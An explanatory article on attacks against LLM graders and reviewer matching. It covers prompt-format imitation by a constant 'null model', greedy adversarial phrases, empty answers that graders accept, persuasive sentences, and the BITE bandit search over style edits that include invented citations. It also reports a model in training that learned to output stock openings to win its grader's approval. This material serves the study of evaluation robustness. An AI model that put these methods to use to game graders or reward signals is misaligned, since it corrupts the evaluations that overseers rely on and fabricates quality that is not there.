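# Rewriting text to change how language-model graders score it and how reviewer matching assigns it

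## How automated graders and reviewer matching read a text

Large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade students' answers, rank chatbots and review scientific papers. Researchers call a model that does this an LLM grader or LLM judge, and call it an AI reviewer when it reviews a paper, usually with a rating. Big conferences also use reviewer matching software, which scores how well each reviewer's past work fits a submitted paper and assigns reviewers based on those scores.

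Automated graders and reviewer-matching software both take the author's wording as input, so two versions of a paper that make the same claims may get different scores or be sent to different reviewers. Authors can exploit this by rewriting a paper for the software while keeping it much the same for a human reader.

### From a text to a score

An LLM grader needs little more than a prompt containing instructions, a rubric that explains what each score means, and the text to be graded. The model writes a reply, and a short program extracts the score. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave twenty models the official review form of ICLR 2027 and each paper's main text without author names. Many of these studies use ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, because it publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Each model had to list strengths, weaknesses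 and questions, fill in three sub-scores, and give a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, wrote their own prompt from the usual conference instructions and asked for an overall rating from 1 to 10.

Rubrics often cover writing, and they should. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 form, whose grounds for rejection include writing so poor that nobody can make out the key claims. A grader's response to wording is therefore a problem only when rewording changes the score without changing the content or the clarity.

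All of this is pointwise scoring, in which the grader rates one text at a time on a scale. In pairwise scoring, the grader compares two texts and chooses the better one. Because models can favour a text for its position in the prompt, careful experimenters run each pair in both orders, as *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) did with a pairwise judge used alongside a pointwise AI reviewer. Many pairwise choices can be combined into a ranking. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) ranked ICLR 2024 submissions this way with a GPT model and accepted 41.0% of the papers that the human process had accepted, roughly how often two independent human committees agree.

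The grading format affects how easily a rewrite can change the result. Pointwise ratings cluster on a few values. Guo's twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers in the main sample. A small improvement in how a paper comes across may therefore leave its rating unchanged, but it can still show up in a finer measure. On 40 papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings did not separate accepted from rejected papers better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its estimates of each paper's percentile reached 0.66. If a pairwise grader has to name a winner, a slight difference in wording may settle a close comparison.

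### Why a second run gives a different score

A language model generates its review one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can lead the critique to focus on a missing experiment or on an elegant proof, and a rating written after the critique will tend to agree with it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation, though rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal probabilities.

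A model can give the same paper different scores when it reviews it more than once. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review the same ten ICLR 2026 papers ten times each. For four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the standard deviation within a paper was about half a point on the 10-point scale. It was 0.85 for GLM-4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland ran a larger test, with 200 ICLR papers, ten runs per paper and nearly 14,000 reviews in all. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. The headline is wrong, because 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not drift. For two other OpenAI models, the share was a little over 30%. Scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of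 papers, depending on the model.

Even a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time on every paper would give ten identical scores in a row to only about 57% of papers. Scores in the Auckland data do vary, but mostly by small amounts, and scores for short student answers follow a similar pattern. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models score 996 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 4. Repeated scores matched exactly only 36% to 72% of the time, but differed by a quarter of a point or less on average.

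A grader can also be consistent because it fails every submission. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had LLM graders assess attempts at open research problems four times each. GPT-6 Astra's overall grade never changed for 86.5% of the attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 was that consistent on only 57.7%. On the later decisions, GPT-6 Astra's results were identical across runs, partly because it passed nothing.

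Human reviewers are noisier still. *APRES* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which two independent committees reached opposite decisions on 23% of the papers they both judged. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.18 between human reviewers' scores for the same paper across ICLR 2026. On a sample of 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49. But models can agree because they make the same errors. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, pooled up to eight AI reviewers from different model families and found that their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Averaging removes less of the error when mistakes are correlated, so the eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

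Anyone testing a rewrite has to distinguish a gain from run-to-run variation in scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, therefore collected eight reviews of each paper before the rewrite and eight after it. If scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.25, so a rise of half a point is probably real. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose standard deviation is 1.24, the standard error is about 0.62, and the same rise could easily be luck. An author who tries fifty versions and keeps the top scorer has also selected partly for luck, and only fresh reviews of that version will show how much of the gain remains.

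An AI reviewer's score depends far more on which model is used than on which run it comes from, so it means little without the model's name and version. In Guo's main sample, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, accepted 82% of papers, while Opus 5.5, from September, accepted 12%. Running either model again changed the decision on one paper. Older OpenAI models were more lenient than either. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which four of six accepted nearly all of 137 papers from a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

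### How reviewer matching works

Reviewer matching estimates how well each reviewer knows a paper's subject, not how good the paper is. The software extracts text from the submission, sometimes only the title and abstract, and turns it into a list of numbers. Some systems use a topic model, which describes a text as a mixture of themes, and others use an embedding, which places similar texts close together. Each reviewer has an archive, a set of past papers that represents their expertise, and the software converts it in the same way. It then compares the submission with each archive to compute a score s(p, r) for every paper p and reviewer r.

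The software then assigns reviewers to all papers at once, because picking the best reviewer for each paper in turn would overload a few popular people. It looks for the assignment with the highest total score in which every paper gets its quota of reviewers, no reviewer exceeds a maximum load, and nobody reviews a close colleague's work. Many conferences also let reviewers bid for papers and factor the bids into the scores.

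When matching maximizes the total score across all papers, a paper's assignment depends partly on other papers' scores, which its author can't change by rewording it. Suppose two reviewers can take one paper each. Reviewer A's match scores are 0.80 for an author's paper and 0.79 for a rival submission, and reviewer B's are 0.78 and 0.60. Although A is the better match for the author's paper, giving it to A yields a total of 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40, while giving it to B yields 0.78 + 0.79 = 1.57, so B gets it. To get A, the author would have to raise A's score for the paper above 0.97 or lower B's below 0.61.

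### Where these systems are in use

Chatbot leaderboards adopted LLM graders early because having people judge thousands of answers is slow and expensive. AlpacaEval, for example, gives a chatbot 805 instructions, has a grader choose between each answer and a reference model's answer, and ranks chatbots by how often their answers win. The "author" here is a company or research group that can train its chatbot to write what the grader prefers.

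The largest official deployment of AI review in science so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The conference drew more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice the previous year's number. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

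The AI reviews at AAAI-26 carried no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, so authors had no AI rating to raise. Rewriting a paper could at most have changed the list of strengths and weaknesses shown to the people deciding on it. In the survey afterwards, 13.8% of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, most clearly for spotting technical errors, but complained that the AI reviews made too much of minor issues. The survey was voluntary, so enthusiasts and critics may both be over-represented.

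Agents4Science 2025, a Stanford-hosted conference open to AI-generated papers, built its reviewing around AI. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) counts 830 reviews of 315 papers by three AI systems.

The AI reviews at ICLR 2026 were not labeled. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) recounts that Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that an AI had written some of the reviews he received and asked for help on social media. Pangram, a maker of AI-detection software, responded. It estimated that about 21% of some 75,800 reviews were fully AI-generated and more than half contained signs of AI use, as Naddaf reported in *Nature*.

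The exact share depends on the detector. A different one, used in *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), flagged close to 45% of that year's ICLR reviews. It also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so a flag doesn't prove that a model formed the judgement. But reviewers also report using LLMs themselves. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers working under a no-LLM policy admitted in the organisers' survey that they had used one. Authors therefore can't safely assume that only people will read a submission, even if the conference forbids LLM use.

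*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews written by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts. GPT-5.5 judged the pairs blind, and former journal editors did the same for a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. Because a model judge may favor the style of model-written text, King and Worthington also tested the judge on human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

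That is strong evidence about feedback but much weaker evidence about deciding which papers to accept. rapidPeer told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal or met a set standard, so the comparison covers how useful the comments were and leaves open whether an AI's rating should decide if a paper is accepted. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the comments led to better papers, or what would happen if science as a whole switched to AI reviewing. The researchers whose drafts were reviewed had also written them for paid human experts and had no reason to tune the wording for a model.

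### The author as adversary

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can change and what the attacker can observe. Here the attacker is the author. Li and colleagues put the aim in symbols. Let x be the original paper, f(x) the AI reviewer's score and V(x) the verdict that responsible human experts would reach. The author looks for a rewrite x′ that makes

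f(x′) as large as possible, subject to |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε and perplexity(x′) ≤ λ.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a low value means predictable, fluent prose. The limit λ rules out gibberish, and ε allows for ordinary noise in human judgement. Informally, a rewrite has to steer the output in the direction the author wants and stay plausible, meaning that an unsuspecting reader would take it for an ordinary, honest text. With reviewer matching, steering means gaining a friendly reviewer or losing a hostile one.

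The condition on V allows a rewrite to change the meaning as long as experts would reach about the same verdict, so a rewrite that exaggerates the contribution can qualify if experts discount the exaggeration. A meaning-preserving rewrite has to meet a stricter test and keep the claims themselves. Because nobody can compute V, Li and colleagues rewrote only the abstract, around 3.5% of a paper's tokens, reasoning that this leaves the merit of the work unchanged. That reasoning is fair for the experiments and analyses, but less so for a reader who would mark a paper down for an inflated abstract.

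An author can observe very little of the real system, because reviews arrive after submission, when it's too late to rewrite. But an author can build a stand-in from the public review form and a commercial model, and test rewrites on that. This is called black-box access because the author sees only the outputs. Reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cost an average of 5.8 cents each at October 2026 prices, so a hundred trial reviews cost about $6. A gain on the stand-in may not carry over, or transfer, to the conference's own system.

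White-box access means that the author can also inspect the system's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind each token, and calculate which wording changes would raise the score most. Open-weight models such as Gemma 3 and GLM-4.7 allow this because anyone can download them. Reviewer matching can be nearly as open. The archives consist largely of published papers, and OpenReview, the platform that runs reviewing for ICLR and many other conferences, publishes its matching code. An author can therefore rebuild much of such a system, but not the thousands of competing submissions that also affect the assignment.

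## Added phrases, empty answers and persuasive language

The simplest way to influence a grader's score is to add a few words to a text without changing its content, or to submit text that has no content. People tried this on essay-scoring software long before LLMs. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) lists known tricks, including repeated passages, gibberish, stray topical keywords and memorised templates that fit almost any question.

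### Essay scoring before LLMs

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate admissions, has long scored essays with a program called e-rater. It measures features that tend to go with good writing and combines them into a score. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts how the program worked and invited them to fool it. The experts were more successful at getting scores that were too high than too low. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) note that later versions of e-rater flag such essays.

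Writing researcher Les Perelman's BABEL Generator turns a few keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. For *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), he submitted 19 pairs of these essays to an ETS practice version of the GRE, and they scored between 4 and 6 on a 6-point scale. ETS's automated grader, e-rater, gave a lot of weight to length, so he stretched some of them to as many as 999 words by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays. Long and unusual words also raised scores, according to a commentary from the National Education Policy Center.

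ETS responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). Cahill, Chodorow and Flor showed that e-rater could flag BABEL essays without harming essays written in good faith, and warned that BABEL was only one kind of gaming. Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist. He had built BABEL as a research tool to show that e-rater rewarded proxies for good writing, and any student could work those proxies into an ordinary essay.

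The neural networks that followed did little better with nonsense, though not all of them rewarded rare words. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two of them on BABEL essays. One essay received 22 points out of 30 from one scorer and 18 from the other. The scorer that gave 18 counted obscure words against the essay and common ones in its favour.

### Length matters less to LLM essay graders

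LLM graders seem to favor length much less than they used to, and on some essays their scores depend on it less than human scores do. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), human essay scores correlated with length at 0.73, while the median for the LLMs was 0.42, with none above 0.51. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a similar gap on one collection of student essays (0.71 for humans, 0.39 for the model). On a second collection, the model's scores tracked length somewhat more closely than the human raters' scores did. The model's main fault was strictness, which affects every student's mark and which students can't exploit.

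Longer essays usually say more, so a correlation between length and score can't show how padding would affect scores. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested this directly by altering answers to an assessment that scores content and ignores writing skill. Duplicating text had inflated scores in earlier, non-LLM systems, but here it generally lowered them. Spelling mistakes made no noticeable difference until they affected more than 30% of characters.

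A student may gain more by letting a model write the whole essay. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a small test on the Estonian school-leaving exam, in which GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays and a GPT-based grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points. The grader gave real students 18.2 on average, and human graders gave them 13.95. The scores alone don't show whether the GPT-4.1 essays were very good or the grader favors prose from its own model family.

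### One phrase for any text

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, asked whether adding a single phrase of up to four words could raise the score of any text. They used two public collections, one of 100 news passages with 16 machine-written summaries each and the other of 60 dialogues with six possible replies each.

Their search builds the phrase word by word. It starts with an empty phrase and takes a large list of English words. It adds each word in turn to the end of a set of training texts, has the grader score them all, and keeps the word that gives the highest average. Then it looks for a second word to follow that one, and so on. If s(x) is the score of text x and p is the phrase so far, the next word is

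w* = the word w that maximises the average of s(x + p + w) over the training texts x.

The search is greedy, so it never goes back to change an earlier word. It needed only 40 summaries or 24 replies. Because it averages over different texts, it favours words that help across all of them over words that suit one summary.

Scoring dozens of texts for every word in a dictionary takes a huge number of queries, so Raina and colleagues ran the search on a surrogate (stand-in) model, FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters. They then tested the finished phrases on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5.

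When the surrogate model scored texts one at a time, adding a four-word phrase raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue replies. A summary with the phrase almost always ranked first among the 16, with an average rank of 1.03, compared with 8.5 expected by chance.

Pairwise scoring held up much better. The phrase for overall quality raised a summary's average probability of winning a comparison from 50% to 51.3%, and the most successful pairwise phrase reached 57.1%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase works less well when the grader can compare the altered text with an unaltered one. Order was another possible explanation, because they ran each pair in both orders and a phrase had to push the grader towards the first text in one run and the second in the other. But when they kept the altered text in one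 position and searched for phrases again, the new phrases worked only slightly better, if at all. Order therefore explains little of the difference, and the rest of the explanation is still a guess.

The added phrases transferred unevenly to the other models. The summary phrase raised Llama 2's average from 3.74 to 4.44 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. For dialogue replies, GPT-3.5's average rose from 2.57 to 3.61 with three added words, then fell to 2.36 with a fourth, probably because the longer phrase fitted the surrogate too closely. These averages fall well short of the abstract's description of unseen models giving maximum scores whatever the text.

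These results are dated, since the four models are from 2023 or earlier. Later work has tried similar attacks on newer graders. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on ten judge models and found no model family that resisted every attack. The standard attacks had only limited success against PAI-Judge, a grading service in real use.

### A constant answer that topped the leaderboards

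In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested AlpacaEval and two similar benchmarks with a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same text for every question. No human judge would prefer that text to a real answer. The grader was a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

The first answers tested praised themselves or claimed to meet every criterion. They won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

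The answer that worked imitated the layout of the grader's prompt. In a pairwise prompt, labels mark where each answer begins and ends. An answer that contains convincing copies of those labels can make the model misidentify the real boundaries and judge a fake comparison. This answer alone won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Zheng and colleagues then put a string of tokens in front of it and changed the string at random, keeping any change that made the grader more likely to choose the null model. This raised the win rate to 86.5%, even though they treated the benchmark's questions as secret and tuned the string on a handful of public ones.

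The best verified real model at the time had 57.5%. The null model also narrowly beat the leader on Arena-Hard-Auto, another pairwise benchmark (83.0 against 82.6), and beat the best score on the pointwise MT-Bench (9.55 against 8.96 out of 10). So the resistance that Raina and colleagues found in pairwise scoring applies to added phrases and does not give general protection. The length correction, which is meant to stop chatbots from winning with long answers, raised the win rate of this very short answer above its raw 76.9%.

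With the smaller, open Llama 3 models as graders, the imitation alone almost never won (2.9% for the 8B and 0.4% for the 70B). Zheng and colleagues think these models are harder to mislead with a counterfeit form because they follow instructions less well. A longer random search raised the win rate to about 95% on both. Keeping the form's exact wording secret gave little protection. With Llama 3 8B as grader, a string tuned only on reworded versions of the form still won 92.1% of comparisons under the official one.

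### Empty answers that pass

The null model took deliberate work, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the flaw they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* by accident while training a model. The model answered questions, a grader compared each answer with a correct reference answer and replied yes or no, and the training reinforced answers that got a yes. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock opening lines for a solution. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these lines correct.

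Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such inputs. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock openings in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. They used five sets of questions, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general science. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of questions for which the grader accepted an answer with no content.

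| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Worst input and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of empty answers to questions from mixed school and university subjects but 28.2% of those to olympiad problems. GPT-4o accepted 3.6% on olympiad problems and 21.5% on grade-school arithmetic. A developer who tested either model on only one subject could easily misjudge how often it accepts empty answers.

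Larger models were not consistently better at rejecting empty answers. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest accepted the fewest, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's, which made it useless as a grader. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined few false positives with good agreement, and the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on LLM graders, attributes this kind of vulnerability to graders solving the problem themselves instead of checking the given answer, which larger models tend to do more. If a capable model's own solution matches the reference, it may mark the response correct even though the student wrote nothing. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation well. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reference and the response, Qwen2.5-72B's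 average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school mathematics. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended science questions, so there must be another cause there as well.

Having graders reason step by step and take a majority vote over five runs had mixed effects. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate of accepting empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Graders that Zhao and colleagues retrained on examples of empty answers accepted almost none.

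### Persuasion in wrong solutions

Mathematics is a clean test of persuasion because persuasive language doesn't change whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions that contained deliberate errors. Human checkers made sure that a grader could follow the reasoning in each one. Fourteen models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence.

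The sentences used seven techniques, which Hwang and colleagues sorted by Aristotle's three modes of persuasion:

- **Logic:** the sentence claims that most people agree with the solution (majority), or that it matches what the grader has approved before (consistency).
- **Emotion:** it compliments the grader (flattery), asks for the author's effort to be repaid (reciprocity), or mentions hardship (pity).
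- **Credibility:** it cites an expert's approval (authority), or ties the solution to the grader's own values (identity).

Hwang and colleagues counted a success whenever a technique raised a grader's average score on a benchmark, however little. Each technique had 24 chances to succeed across the four graders they report in most detail. Reciprocity succeeded in 23, consistency in 22, majority in 11 and pity in 7. Consistency produced the largest average gain, 3.55%.

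That average leaves out every case in which the score fell. Even so, a rise of 3.55% is small, adding about an eighth of a point to a score of 3.5. The largest gain from a single technique among the four graders was 8%, when the consistency technique raised the score GPT-3.5 gave on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. The choice of grader affected scores much more. With no persuasion, GPT-3.5 gave an average of 4.20 to incorrect solutions to one set of problems, while GPT-4o gave the same solutions 2.92.

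Hwang and colleagues conclude that every grader is vulnerable, but their figures for GPT-4o support a milder reading. GPT-4o's score rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and fell in the other 28. Claiming majority support lowered the score on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. An author who didn't know which techniques raised GPT-4o's scores would have done better to use none of them.

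Combining techniques had a bigger effect on Qwen2.5-14B, the only grader on which combinations were tested. Consistency and identity together raised its scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. The same model also compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions. Adding a consistency appeal to one solution in each pair raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, while the other's barely changed (41% to 40.5%), so nearly all of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties.

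Telling the grader to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make persuasion more effective, because the grader often included the persuasive claim in its justification for the score.

Persuasion also works on graders of student code. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) tested six models on 25,000 altered submissions and found that all of them were susceptible and that even the strongest occasionally made severe grading errors.

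### What newer graders catch, and what people would

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (January 2026) tested most of these tricks together. It gave a short-answer grader 1,000 examples each of near-empty answers, persuasive appeals and text that mimicked a scoring format. The grader rejected more than 90% of each kind, and its failures resembled the earlier ones. It sometimes filled in a correct justification from the reference for a one-word answer, and occasionally gave partial credit for a student's claim to have answered well. A failure rate of several percent is tolerable if one student tries a trick once, but much less tolerable in training, where a model makes many thousands of attempts and learns from each one that succeeds.

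These methods all add words that contribute nothing to the task. The words resemble either the grader's own instructions or things that often accompany good work, such as praise, an expert's approval or the opening of a solution. The instructions and the submission share one prompt, so the model has to distinguish the text it should follow from the text it should grade.

A person would notice most of these additions at once. Raina's phrases are strings of approving words that don't form a sentence, and the null model gives the same answer to every question. A teacher would not mark a blank page correct. These texts steer the grader, but they aren't plausible, so they don't solve the author's problem.

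Simple software checks are worse at detecting such text. Raina and colleagues tried to detect their added phrases by perplexity, on a test set in which half the texts had a phrase attached. Their detector reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.70 to 0.82, while flagging every text would score 0.67. Zheng and colleagues set a perplexity filter just loose enough to pass every answer from a real GPT-4 model, and the null model's imitation answer passed it too.

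Added words have to look plausible only if somebody reads the text, and nobody reads every answer in a training run or a leaderboard submission. An author whose paper will have human readers can try to hide the added words, as some have done with instructions to AI reviewers. Some persuasive sentences wouldn't need hiding. For example, a remark that an expert has checked the solution looks odd in a mathematics exam but is normal in the acknowledgements of a research paper.

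## Style edits learned from a grader's scores

The scores GPT-4o gave fell more often than they rose when Hwang and colleagues added persuasive sentences, so a trick that works on one grader may not work on another. An author who can see a grader's scores can find out what works on it by trial and error. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Turning Bias into Bugs*. Their program, BITE ("bias exploration and exploitation"), edits an answer, gets a score for the new version, and uses the change in score to choose its next edit. It needs only black-box access to the grader.

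### Eight edits and a small pool of answers

Yang and colleagues took their eight kinds of edit from earlier research on what LLM graders prefer. Five change how an answer looks or sounds by lengthening it with redundant sentences, giving it a cheerful tone, adding an emoji, adding formatting such as headings and bold type, or turning it into a list of labelled data fields. The other three add a loosely related fact, a claim that other people rate the answer highly, or a citation of an invented book.

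Yang and colleagues describe all eight edits as preserving the meaning, which is hard to defend for the last three. An invented citation is a false claim, and GPT-5 rated it the lowest of all the edits for preserving meaning. Some of BITE's gains may therefore come from false statements rather than style.

Each round of BITE works as follows:

1. BITE picks an answer at random from a pool of up to three. At the start, the pool holds only the original answer.
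2. An embedding model turns the question and the answer into a list of numbers, x.
3. A learning rule uses x to choose one of the eight edits.
4. A small helper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, applies the edit.
5. The grader scores the new answer. The reward is this score minus the score of the answer that the helper edited.
6. BITE updates its estimate for that edit and adds the new answer to the pool. If the pool now holds more than three answers, BITE drops the one with the lowest score.

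Edits can accumulate because an answer in the pool may already contain earlier ones. The pool also keeps only what worked, regardless of how BITE chooses its edits.

### Choosing the next edit

The learning rule comes from research on bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also gets some information before each choice, and the best machine may depend on it. The gambler sees only the chosen machine's payout.

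*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, a rule for choosing stories for Yahoo's front page. The context described the reader and the available stories, and the reward was a click. For BITE, the context is the question and the current answer, the options are the eight edits, and the reward is the change in score.

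LinUCB computes an index for each edit b and picks the edit with the highest one:

index(b) = xᵀθ_b + α √(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

The first term, xᵀθ_b, is the predicted change in score. It multiplies each number in x by the weight BITE has learned for it for edit b, and adds up the results. The square root measures how uncertain that prediction is. The matrix A_b records the contexts in which BITE has tried the edit, so the uncertainty shrinks with every trial on a similar text. The exploration weight α sets how much uncertainty counts in an edit's favour.

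A_b starts as the identity matrix, and the vector v_b starts as all zeros. After a trial with reward r, BITE adds xxᵀ to A_b and r·x to v_b, then recalculates the weights as θ_b = A_b⁻¹v_b.

Suppose x is the number 1 and α is 1. An untried edit has A = 1 and v = 0, so its predicted gain is 0, its uncertainty is 1 and its index is 1. BITE tries one edit, and the score rises by a point. For that edit, A becomes 2 and v becomes 1. Its predicted gain is then 1/2 and its uncertainty is √(1/2), or about 0.71, so its index is 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21. This is higher than the untried edits' index of 1, so BITE uses the same edit again.

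This time the score doesn't change. A becomes 3, v stays at 1, and the index falls to 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91. BITE now switches to an untried edit, whose index is 1. If α were 0, BITE would have stayed with the first edit, because its predicted gain of 0.33 is still higher than the 0 predicted for an untried edit.

After the first trial, the rule predicts a gain of half a point, even though the edit gained a full point. The starting value A = 1 acts like one earlier trial with no gain, so a single lucky score raises the prediction less.

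### Results on chatbot answers

Yang and colleagues tested BITE on questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto with five graders: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. BITE had 25 interactions with the grader per attack. In pointwise grading, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the original answers and the graders scored answers from 1 to 9. In pairwise grading, the grader compared each answer with one from GPT-4o, in both orders. A win counted as 1 and a loss as −1 on AlpacaEval, while Arena-Hard's five possible verdicts ran from −2 to 2.

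BITE's average gain ranged from 1.35 points with Llama to 2.01 with Qwen. The abstract gives this as 1–2 points on a 9-point scale, but the averages probably mix pointwise and pairwise results. In a separate test with Qwen as the grader, BITE gained 2.69 points in pointwise grading and 1.42 in pairwise grading, and the 2.01 average is close to the midpoint of those two figures. The pointwise gains are therefore larger than the abstract suggests. Average scores rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard, close to the maximum of 9.

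The added phrases that Raina and colleagues tested barely affected pairwise scoring, but BITE flipped 65% to 79% of pairwise verdicts in the attacker's favour, depending on the benchmark and question type.

BITE also gained more than prompt injection, which adds text meant to override the grader's instructions. The best of five injection methods gained 1.08 to 1.29, depending on the grader. The best of three jailbreak methods, which are designed to make models break their rules, gained 1.09 to 1.86. With DeepSeek-R1, the best jailbreak gained 1.86, close to BITE's 1.91. The injection methods had one attempt, while BITE and the jailbreaks had 25, so part of BITE's lead over injection may come from the extra attempts.

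White-box access didn't help much. JudgeDeceiver, a white-box attack, ran for 600 steps on three small open models. With 25 steps, BITE did better on two of them and slightly worse on Qwen3-8B (1.91 against 2.00). JudgeDeceiver gained nothing on a DeepSeek reasoning model. Yang and colleagues think this is because the attack targets the first words of the grader's reply, where a reasoning model puts its reasoning instead of its verdict.

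### How much the learning adds

Yang and colleagues also ran simpler methods, which help show where the gains come from. In a single rewrite, they ask a model once to make the answer clearer and more helpful without adding facts. In repeated rewriting, they make the same request every round and use BITE's pool. In random editing, they use the pool and all eight edits but pick each edit at random. The table shows the average gain for questions with factual answers and for open-ended questions.

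| Benchmark and grading | Questions | Single rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | Factual | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | Open-ended | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | Factual | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | Open-ended | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
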